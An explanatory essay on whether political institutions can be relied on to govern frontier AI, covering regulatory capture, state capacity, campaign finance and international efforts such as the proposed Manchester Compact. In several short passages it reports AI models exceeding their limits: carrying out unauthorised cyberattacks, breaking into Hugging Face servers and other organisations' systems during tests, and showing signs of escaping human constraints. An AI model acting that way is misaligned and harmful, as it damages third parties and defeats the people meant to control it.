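# Can political institutions be relied on to steer advanced AI? How far good outcomes depend on competent and incorruptible government

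## Who governs advanced AI, and what competence and incorruptibility mean here

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them are called frontier developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best known. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract without a separate design for each job. A model at the frontier today will look ordinary in a year or two, so legislators struggle to write a definition that lasts. The Associated Press noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) that two years earlier people mostly knew AI for simple jobs such as looking things up and making pictures. Frontier models now solve complicated problems in many steps on their own and write their own internal code. Some have also carried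 out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Many plans for making advanced AI turn out well rely on governments to set the rules. They assume that legislators and regulators will understand the technology, act in time and serve the public. How much that assumption matters depends on which decisions governments make about AI, and on who makes them.

### The decisions

Six kinds of public decision bear most directly on frontier AI. One is whether a developer must let somebody else examine a model before its public release, and who sees the results. The examiner may be a government office or a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests or audits AI models and is neither the developer nor the government. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat running for Senate majority leader, wants to make independent evaluation of the leading companies mandatory, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*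 (Giella, 2026).

Licensing goes further, because a developer may not release a model until the government approves it. Under a blocking power, the developer may release the model unless the government forbids it. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill with a blocking power in September 2026. The difference matters a great deal when the agency is weak, because an agency too overworked to act stops every release under licensing but allows every release under a blocking power.

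Liability rules determine who pays after harm has occurred, and courts do most of the judging. The same Senate draft includes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Export controls restrict the chips and other technology that companies may sell abroad. Less visibly, government agencies can write safety conditions into their contracts when they buy AI, often without any new law.

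The law is unclear on whether officials could use emergency powers to stop AI development immediately. Senator Bernie Sanders has declared AI a national emergency and called for a pause on advanced systems, but his declaration has no legal force because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives that power to the president. In *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), technology governance specialist Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek she was unsure whether any legal mechanism existed for an industry-wide federal slowdown. She thought existing export controls and product liability were likelier restraints.

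### Who makes them

In the United States, no single body holds these powers. Congress writes laws, approves spending, and can summon company executives and government officials to testify. The president signs or vetoes bills and nominates the heads of agencies, whom the Senate must confirm. The president also directs much of the agencies' work, partly through executive orders, which don't need a vote in Congress.

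Agencies do the detailed work. For frontier AI the Commerce Department matters most, because it administers the export controls on advanced chips and houses CAISSI, its AI testing centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and then went by CAISI until 2026. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). This would make the centre much harder for a president to close than if it rested on an executive decision.

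Courts decide liability suits and strike down agency rules that go beyond what Congress allowed. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a vaguely worded AI statute would now leave more to judges. States also legislate, unless Congress pre-empts them by passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. A bipartisan House draft would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

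Dividing power this way makes it harder for one bad official to do lasting damage. It also favours inaction, because opponents of a federal statute need to win in only one of several places, while its supporters have to win in nearly all of them.

Other governments oversee AI differently. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models and the Commission can fine them. The United Kingdom has no equivalent act. Its existing regulators apply existing law in their own sectors, and the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, largely by agreement with the developers. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before they offer the public generative AI services that could sway public opinion. Chinese officials can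 therefore block a release that American officials could only discourage. But the Communist Party has authority over both the regulator and the courts, and Chinese citizens have no competitive election or independent court through which to hold those officials accountable.

### Six things an official needs

"Competent" and "incorruptible" together cover at least six qualities, and a government can have some without the others. A hypothetical case makes it easier to see where each one matters.

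Suppose Congress has given an official, Marian Holt, the power to block unsafe models. A developer plans to release a new model in ten days. Holt's testers have found that in 3 of 40 attempts the model, with its safeguards on, broke into a simulated company network. They want six weeks to learn whether this is a real hazard or a quirk of the test. The developer replies that its own tests found no such behavior, and that a rival will use the six weeks to overtake it. Holt could reasonably delay the release or allow it.

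Holt first needs knowledge, because the company knows more about its product than she does. It may have run thousands of similar tests, while she has 40 runs and the company's summary. Merve Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told a House committee in March 2023 that the government lacked both the laws and the expertise to manage the changes under way. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall this testimony in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

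Holt also needs capacity in the narrow sense of staff, money, computers and legal powers. She may know which experiment would settle the matter but have nobody free to run it, or no right to demand a copy of the model without its safeguards. Speed is a separate problem, because even a flawless answer in week six is little use if the model was released in week two. State capacity is the broader term for a government's ability to carry out what it decides, which depends on staff, skill, money, information, legal powers and speed.

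Economists divide state capacity in other ways. Spruk (2026), in *Statehood Without Capacity*, treats a state's effectiveness as a function of four things: control over force, public finance, administration and the credibility of its law. Spruk assumes, but does not show, that strengthening any one of them never reduces the value of a gain in another, and may increase it (in calculus terms, no cross-partial derivative is negative). The paper is about fragile states, which are very different from AI regulators, but the assumption does fit Holt's office, where ten more testers will do little for her if the law gives them nothing to test.

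The next two qualities are independence from industry and independence from the ruling politician. Together they make up regulatory independence, which is the extent to which an oversight body can reach and publish conclusions that the industry or the head of government dislikes. An official can easily have one without the other. Holt might refuse every call from the company and still drop the matter because the president has promised a launch on Friday. Political pressure can also favour delay for reasons unrelated to safety. If the company's chief executive has quarrelled with the president, the White House may want the six-week delay whatever the tests show.

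Finally, accountability to the public means that outsiders can find out what Holt decided and why, challenge it, and eventually replace the people responsible. Even if she is expert, quick and honest, she is not accountable if she decides in secret. Hickok and Rotenberg object to the secrecy of the off-the-record meetings on AI that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, arranged for senators in 2023.

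Accountability has little force if nobody is watching, so it depends a good deal on salience, the amount of attention ordinary voters pay to an issue. The evidence from the 2026 midterms is mixed. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign about the cost of living and perceived corruption. Both can be true if many voters were thinking of how data centres affect their electricity bills. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, it cannot show how many voters would notice, or care, what Holt does with her 3 in 40.

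These qualities also conflict. The people who know most about frontier models are the people who build them, so the easiest way for Holt to learn is through contact with them, which may weaken her independence. Protecting her from the president also makes her less accountable to the voters who chose the president. A public comment period would make her more accountable, but it would take weeks she does not have.

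### Four ways to the same decision

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a law comes to serve the regulated industry, or another organised interest, at the public's expense, with or without bribery. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, use a narrower definition that covers only industry. They asked 17 AI policy experts how capture might happen in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems officials take up. Thirteen named advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture, which works through status. Bribery was not among the most common answers. These numbers record the impressions of a small group and do not measure influence, but they suggest where informed people think the problem lies. The wider definition is still useful because a rival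 developer or an advocacy group could capture Holt's office too, and might want the delay.

Suppose Holt approves the model's release on schedule, perhaps because the company paid her. That would be bribery, the crime of exchanging money or favours for an official act. If she was bribed, the test results didn't affect her decision, and she would have signed even if the model had broken in 30 times out of 40.

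Suppose instead that nobody pays Holt. The chair of the committee that sets her budget faces a hard election, and a super PAC with donors in the AI industry has started buying advertisements in the chair's state. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The chair calls Holt to ask why a small office is holding up an American product. All of this is legal. Holt still weighs the evidence, but she also considers next year's budget, and so she wants a stronger case for delay than she otherwise would.

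Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, argued in a post quoted by Newsweek that technology executives write the rules for their own companies and fund politicians through PACs. He doubts Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it". Massie was answering Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said he would push for strong guardrails, so the accusation covers companies that ask for regulation as well as those that resist it. Only the record of spending and votes can show how far it is right.

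A third possibility is that Holt's husband owns shares in the developer. This would be a conflict of interest, which means an official has a private stake in a decision they make or influence, whether or not that breaks a law. Holt would also have a conflict if she hoped to run the company's policy team next year. That kind of conflict comes from the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and the organisations it regulates. Holt may still decide as a disinterested person would, but nobody else can check, and she may not know herself. If the shares are sold or she steps aside from the decision, nobody has to prove what motivated her.

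Finally, there may be no money involved. Holt talks to the company's safety team three times a week. They are clever and candid, and a couple of them are old classmates. Her critics outside government write angry letters and get the technical details wrong. After two years of this, she sees 3 in 40 as the team does, as the sort of noise every new model produces, and she approves the release in good conscience. No law forbids this, and disclosure would reveal only that she met the team often. Her agreement with industry does not prove capture, because the team may be right, in which case Holt has simply learned something. A better test is whether she would hold the same view after hearing the opposite case from people who are just as well informed and have nothing to gain. Third-party evaluators might be able to provide that.

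Holt's memo explaining the release could be identical in all four cases. A country could fully enforce its bribery laws and still have a captured regulator.

### The position in December 2026

Holt's blocking power does not exist. The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. The White House sent Congress a blueprint in March 2026, but by August no federal framework had made it out of committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026). In September there was still no consensus and President Trump still opposed regulation, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). One of the more detailed proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with bipartisan support. It would require independent audits, incident reporting and risk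 assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027. The Associated Press' *Democrats usher in new era with resounding sweep* (2026) counts at least 54 Democratic seats out of 100 in the Senate, and the total could reach 56, according to a letter of 19 November from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). In the letter, the office complains that the Senate is acting too slowly on AI and asks the candidates for majority leader to consider a select committee with the resources to keep pace.

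Even 56 seats would fall well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Trump has said he will become "Mr. Veto", and then that the two sides will probably make deals. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for a light-touch law that both sides could accept. Without the president's signature, the new majorities can still investigate, and the Senate can refuse to confirm his nominees. The majorities will also have strong influence over the 12 annual spending bills, including the one that funds the Commerce Department.

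## The argument that AI outcomes depend on the quality of government

People who want governments to steer AI rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers compete with one another, and the competition pushes them to take risks whose costs fall mostly on other people.
2. Only governments can bind every developer, including the unwilling ones.
3. Binding rules make AI safer only if officials notice a danger, understand it, decide what to do about it, enforce the decision and revise it as the technology changes.
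4. How well AI turns out therefore depends on those officials.

Proponents seldom spell out the whole argument. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary that calls for rebuilding the government's expertise, states the conclusion in its title. A wider range of people support the premises, and some of them would not accept the conclusion.

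### The premises and the people who hold them

Economists call a cost imposed on outsiders an externality. Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests earns a developer $100 million and adds $400 million of expected damage, of which the developer would have to pay only $50 million. The developer gains $50 million overall, and everybody else loses $350 million. A conscientious chief executive might run the tests anyway, but if a rival skips them and takes the developer's customers, the board will question that decision.

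AI developers have already harmed outsiders while testing their models. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and other security gaps. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a Chinese news article on AI regulation, reports both incidents. They are good evidence that the risks fall on others, but not that competition is to blame, since a developer with no rivals could also have run a badly isolated test.

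AI executives were among those who signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) quotes the statement and raises the standard economic worry that market incentives alone may not make companies account for the wider social costs of a technology still in development.

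Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, said in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that he had already argued in September that governments should make the biggest decisions about AI and not leave them to technology companies.

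Burnham is talking about who ought to decide, but the argument depends on a claim about who is able to. That claim is fairly secure inside one country. A developer can leave a trade association that writes a safety code, and an insurer can demand precautions only from companies that want insurance, but a government can fine a company that never agreed to anything. Lawsuits rest on the same power, because a court relies on the state to collect damages. The claim is much weaker across borders. If Congress gave Marian Holt, the hypothetical official with ten days to judge a new model, power over every developer in California, she would still have none over a developer in Beijing.

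Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has also made this point, saying on 3 November that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

The longest premise requires officials to do five things, and they could fail at any of them. One is noticing, which could become harder as AI develops. AI agents already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments for the companies that built them, although people still set the priorities. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute warns that if this work speeds up AI progress, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards. The institute adds that progress could also slow down.

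The volume of AI legislation makes it hard to understand. American legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and Carvão and colleagues report that many policymakers and analysts now use commercial language models to interpret and even score them. The scores change with the model and the wording of the prompt, and the values built into them are rarely visible. A legislator who relies on these models may also be using a company's product to evaluate a law that would bind that company.

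Governments deciding how to steer AI face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and change is expensive. Legal scholars also describe a pacing problem, in which legislatures and courts are built to move more slowly than engineers. This affects enforcement and revision too. A rule that suited the models of 2024 may not cover those of 2026 at all, in which case an inspector could enforce it faithfully to no effect.

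### How the odds multiply

The percentages in this part are invented. They show how the argument behaves, and nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose officials have an 80% chance of getting each of the five steps right, given that they got the earlier ones right. The chance that they get all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A government that seems fairly reliable at each step can therefore fail about two times in three. A modest improvement at every step, from 80% to 95%, would more than double its chance of getting all five right, to about 77%.

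A single unreliable step can make the whole process likely to fail. If four steps each succeed 95% of the time and enforcement succeeds only 20% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 16% of the time. Perfecting the other four steps would raise that to only 20%. A country in that position should spend any extra money on inspectors before it hires more scientists.

This calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, the number of steps is arbitrary. Splitting enforcement into "inspect" and "penalise", with 80% for each, lowers the result from 33% to 26%, although nothing about the government has changed. Second, governments can try again. With three independent attempts, each with a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. But retries help only if the first failure is survivable and its cause is gone by the second attempt. A legislature that failed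 because its members didn't understand the technology will probably fail the same way next year.

By contrast, adding safeguards that back each other up raises the chance of success, because only one of them has to work. Suppose a government testing office, a private auditor, and the threat of a lawsuit would each prevent a given disaster half the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so at least one works 87.5% of the time.

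Now suppose a shared cause disables all three 40% of the time, but each still works half the time overall. Each must then work five times in six (0.5 ÷ 0.6) in the remaining 60% of cases, and all three fail together in only one in 216 of those cases. The chance that at least one works is therefore 0.6 × 215/216, or about 60%.

| How often a shared cause disables all three safeguards | Chance that at least one works |
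|---|---|
| Never (failures independent) | 87.5% |
| 20% of the time | 76% |
| 40% of the time | 60% |
| 50% of the time | 50% |

The three safeguards in every row each work half the time, so an inspector who checked them one by one would find no difference between the best system and the worst. Adding a fourth safeguard exposed to the same shared cause does not help either. If that cause occurs 40% of the time, the total stays at 60%, because it cannot exceed the share of cases in which the cause is absent.

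It is easy to find causes that could make several AI safeguards fail together. The testing office, the auditor and the lawyers may all depend on the developer's own account of how its model behaves, and may all use the same commercial language model to interpret it. Congress could also remove two of the three with one bill that cut the office's budget and shielded developers from lawsuits. Safeguards outside government therefore reduce a country's dependence on its officials only to the extent that the safeguards still work when the officials fail.

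### What else might decide the outcome

A formula helps in comparing the argument with its competitors. Let *r* be the risk of a disaster if the government does nothing, *f* the fraction of that risk an effective rule would remove, and *q* the chance that officials get through all five steps. The remaining risk is then *r* × (1 − *q* × *f*). If *r* is 10% and *f* is one half, a government with a 33% chance of getting through all five steps leaves a risk of 8.4%, and one with a 77% chance leaves 6.1%. In this example, better government lowers the risk by about two percentage points. That would be an enormous gain if the disaster were grave enough, but most of the risk would remain under either government.

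Many engineers would say that outcomes depend almost entirely on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If it is easy, *r* is close to zero and clumsy officials do little damage. If nobody knows how, *f* is close to zero, because even brilliant officials cannot require a technique that does not exist. The AI Security Institute supported the more pessimistic view when it wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

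But *f* depends on what the rule says. A rule that tells developers to use the best available safeguards removes little risk if those safeguards are poor. Forbidding them to build a certain kind of model until better safeguards exist might remove a great deal, but such a ban would be far harder to pass and enforce because it would cost the companies more. So technical difficulty makes the quality of government irrelevant only when the rule is undemanding. The effect of a strict rule depends almost entirely on whether officials can refuse what companies want and enforce that refusal.

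A different view is that a few company leaders determine how AI turns out. They see a new model's behaviour before any official does, and they can cancel a release the same day. Burnham's conduct gives this view some support. Over the weekend before he announced his plan, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked what they were seeing in their research, and arranged to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Britain has no general AI statute, so the prime minister could only ask the companies to be transparent.

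Executives probably do matter more than any minister over a few weeks, but the case for this is weaker over several years. A chief executive's restraint binds only one company, competitors may not copy it, and a board can replace the chief executive. Governments also affect whether executives can profit from carelessness. In the example of the skipped tests, a court that made the developer pay the full $400 million would turn a $50 million gain into a $300 million loss, so even an unscrupulous executive would run the tests.

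Rivalry between countries is a more serious difficulty for the argument, because it can defeat even competent and honest officials. Suppose Holt is expert, honest and quick, and believes that a six-week delay would give the lead to a foreign developer with weaker safeguards. She may allow the release, and so might anyone else in her position. Carvão and colleagues describe an American debate that treats AI as a winner-takes-all race, in which doubters can seem unpatriotic and people who urge caution go unheard. If governments everywhere see AI this way, replacing their officials will change little.

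The reply is that governments create much of this rivalry and can reduce some of it. At their September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, ifeng reported. Talks fall far short of limiting what either side may build, and no country can end a race by itself. The objection therefore seriously weakens the argument if it claims that one good government is enough, but much less so if it claims that both sides need competent officials.

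The last competing view holds that government action makes matters worse, so less of it is safer. Its classic source is the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Imagine a rule that would save each of 300 million people $10 and cost one company $1 billion. The public would gain three times what the company would lose, but the company can afford many lobbyists, while hardly anybody will give up an evening for $10. On this view, regulatory capture is the expected outcome.

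Carvão and colleagues list further ways regulation can backfire. Rules can burden small companies more than their large competitors, lock early guesses about a technology into law, or push developers into countries with laxer rules, where their work is harder to see. American Vice-President JD Vance made a similar case at the AI summit in Paris, where he warned against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a more developed case, specifically against a central regulator.

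Whether regulation is worth attempting depends on how often it backfires, which is an empirical question. Suppose a government passes a good rule a third of the time, halving the risk, and a bad rule another third of the time, raising the risk by half. On average, this is no better than doing nothing. If it passes good rules 77% of the time and bad ones 10%, it cuts the average risk by about a third. Sceptics and advocates of regulation may therefore agree that outcomes depend on the quality of government, and disagree only about how good a particular government is.

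That makes the sceptic's position stronger as advice to a weak government than as a general theory, but even as advice it has gaps. A government that waits may find it harder to act later, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. And a state that writes no rules for companies can itself still abuse AI.

### More than one government

Frontier developers work in more than one country, so the argument has to apply to several governments. Whether bad government in one of these countries undoes the work of the others depends on the kind of danger.

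Suppose one power has the 77% chain and another has the 33% chain. If a disaster in either would reach everywhere, as it might with a model that can copy itself across the internet, both governments have to succeed. The chance that both do is 0.77 × 0.33, or about 25%. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The better government is nearly as exposed as its neighbour, even if it manages its own risks well.

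Other dangers can be averted if just one government succeeds. If either of the same two governments can find a flaw that many models share and publish the repair, the chance that at least one does so is about 85%. And some harms stay within one country, such as when a welfare agency wrongly cuts off claimants because of a faulty model. In such cases, a neighbour's incompetence does not harm the well-governed country.

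The first pattern is the worrying one for frontier AI, partly because models cross borders easily. According to figures that ifeng attributes to a study by MIT and Hugging Face, Chinese open models (whose files anyone can download and run) made up 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, and American ones 15.8%. A model that Chinese officials let a company release can be running in Ohio the next day, and an American model can reach China just as quickly. Well-governed countries can still defend themselves, for example by hardening their own networks and restricting the sale of advanced chips, so a bad government elsewhere undoes only part of their work.

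Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact aims to raise the standard everywhere at once. Britain chairs the G20 group of the world's largest economies in 2027, and on 30 November he said he would use the position to seek agreement on four "guardrails". First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should have reason to be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

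The guardrails are strong on two of the five steps, noticing and understanding, because they provide the incident reports and outside checks that an official like Holt lacks. They are weak on the other steps, since the published version doesn't specify who would decide that a model is too dangerous and sets no penalty for a developer that ignores the decision. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, and those may fill in some of the detail.

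Stan points out that the G20 cannot compel anybody, although national governments often cite its agreed wording when they act at home. The United States, which chairs the group in 2026, set out in September to persuade the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI while it was still arguing over policy at home. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, Burnham has to win over Washington, accommodate China's ambitions and withstand pressure from the technology companies, all on a tight timetable.

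The leaders' summit that would adopt the compact is in November 2027, and Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait that long to act. Yet his government is putting the international agreement ahead of a British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is reasonable because a British statute would do little about models built in California or Hangzhou, but it also means Britain will spend a year asking other governments for commitments it has not yet written into its own law.

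China's government has made statements that sound compatible with the compact. At the briefing on 3 November, Wang promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Officials would regularly review the rules and amend outdated ones, a step that many plans leave out. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also offered companies transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes", where they can test products under looser rules. These are still promises, and China has separate regulations on AI but no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the day after the briefing.

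Two weeks later, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much starker warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", or runaway self-improvement, AI might develop goals that people never intended and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that no country could contain such risks by itself. Qiushi's website ran the passage again on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), so the journal's editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

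Qing Yuan's account of why governance fails also fits the five-step premise closely. International standards take years to negotiate. Countries agree on broad principles and then cannot turn them into matching laws. In several incidents in 2026, a single flaw in a widely used open model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and incompatible rules on reporting such flaws delayed the response. One well-informed government might have limited the danger for everybody if it had been able to share what it knew.

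It is hard to judge how much weight to give these statements. They show that people with official standing in Beijing will describe loss of control in much the same terms as the British prime minister, which makes it harder to argue that China would never discuss the subject. But they also serve Chinese interests. The essay blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and it defends each state's right to choose how it regulates AI. A government could endorse the whole essay without accepting any outside inspection.

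Because trust is low, Qing Yuan suggests that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and work up to harder ones. Diplomats often build trust this way, but it takes years, and the danger the essay describes may not leave that much time. The incident channel agreed in September addresses that danger more directly, but it will help only if officials on both sides learn of an incident in time and are allowed to use it.

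## Campaign money and legislators

Officials like Marian Holt have only the powers that legislators give them, and American legislators need a great deal of money to stay in office. It is hard to measure how often that money leads a legislator to pressure an official, as the committee chair pressured Holt, because donations can work in at least four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Donors may help elect candidates who already agree with them. This changes who sits in Congress without changing any legislator's mind, and the evidence for it would be that these candidates win more often than similar candidates do without the money. Donations may also buy access, such as a meeting or a returned call. To detect that, a researcher needs to compare meeting requests that differ only in whether the person asking has donated.

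Donations may also change how a legislator votes. Showing this requires evidence that the same legislator votes differently because of the money. A correlation between taking oil money and voting for oil isn't enough, since oil companies give to legislators who already support them.

The last possibility is deterrence. A senator may drop a licensing bill after seeing a super PAC spend against a colleague, even though no one has donated to the senator or spent money against them. Campaign filings won't record this, so the evidence would have to come from abandoned drafts, consultants' advice to candidates, or legislators who admit they backed down.

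### Research on donations

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies don't donate far more if donations buy policy, a puzzle the economist Gordon Tullock had raised three decades earlier. Defence contractors and their staff gave about $10.6 million in the 2000 election cycle, while the government was spending roughly $134 billion a year on defence procurement. The researchers reviewed about 40 studies of donations and recorded votes. In around three-quarters of the results, money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes away from what donors wanted. They concluded that most donors give for much the same reasons that people join a club or support a cause.

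That is good evidence against companies routinely buying votes, but it has two gaps. Super PACs did not exist in 2003, and a corporate PAC could give a candidate only $10,000 per election cycle, counting the primary and the general election. Recorded votes also come late in a bill's life. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found in *Buying Time* (1990) that donations were associated with more work by friendly members in House committees, where a bill can die without a vote.

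Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan offered a different answer to Tullock's puzzle in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In their model, an interest group can offer money to a legislator and threaten to give it to the legislator's opponent, and if the threat works, the group doesn't have to pay.

Suppose a group has $10 million, and 50 legislators each believe it might spend the money against them. The group spends it all against one, and the other 49 drop their bills. The filings show $10 million spent in a single district, but the group spent only about $200,000 for each legislator it influenced. If all 50 had dropped their bills at the start, the filings would show no spending.

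The evidence on access is stronger, because Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), they worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone due to attend was a donor, but the researchers decided at random whether the request called them "local campaign donors" or "local constituents". Senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part when the request mentioned donors. The member of Congress or chief of staff was available for 12.5% of the requests that mentioned donors and 2.4% of those that mentioned constituents. These percentages rest on about a dozen meetings, all requested by one group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also measured access rather than votes, but people who get to explain a subject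 as technical as frontier AI to officials have an advantage.

In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether companies profit when the candidates they favour win. They compared the share prices of companies whose candidates had barely won with those of companies whose candidates had barely lost. Luck decides many close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The researchers also tracked share prices as prediction markets changed their odds on Senate races. On average, they found no sign that companies gained when their candidates won. But comparing companies misses benefits that a whole industry shares. If a friendly senator blocks an AI licensing law, for example, developers that gave nothing gain as much as the donor.

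*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known study in this field, though it does not measure donations. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each one, they recorded what people on middle incomes wanted, what people at the 90th percentile of income wanted and which side the main interest groups took, and then checked whether the change happened within four years. In a statistical model that included all three, affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence, and people on middle incomes had almost none.

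*When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that the study's two income groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) showed that the study's model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes and tended to underestimate the middle group's influence. Someone at the 90th percentile of income is also a well-paid professional, not a billionaire who funds a super PAC, so the study provides little evidence about whether a few very rich donors can decide AI policy.

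Research on whether campaigning wins elections helps explain where AI groups spent their money. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. They found effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. The parties' main super PACs also rarely spend large sums in primaries, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), so an outside group spending a few million dollars faces less competition.

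### Two networks with opposite demands

Most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms came through two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, puts their contribution at $25 million.

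Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network, by Gage's account, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

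Both networks have commercial interests behind them. Leading the Future's donors have invested in companies that strict rules might slow down, and Anthropic could gain from rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors. This doesn't show that either side is insincere, but a legislator who owes a seat to either Public First or Leading the Future is indebted to a frontier developer's allies.

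Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and the advertisements often have nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. An advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement, while an AI super PAC's advertisement in Texas described a Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

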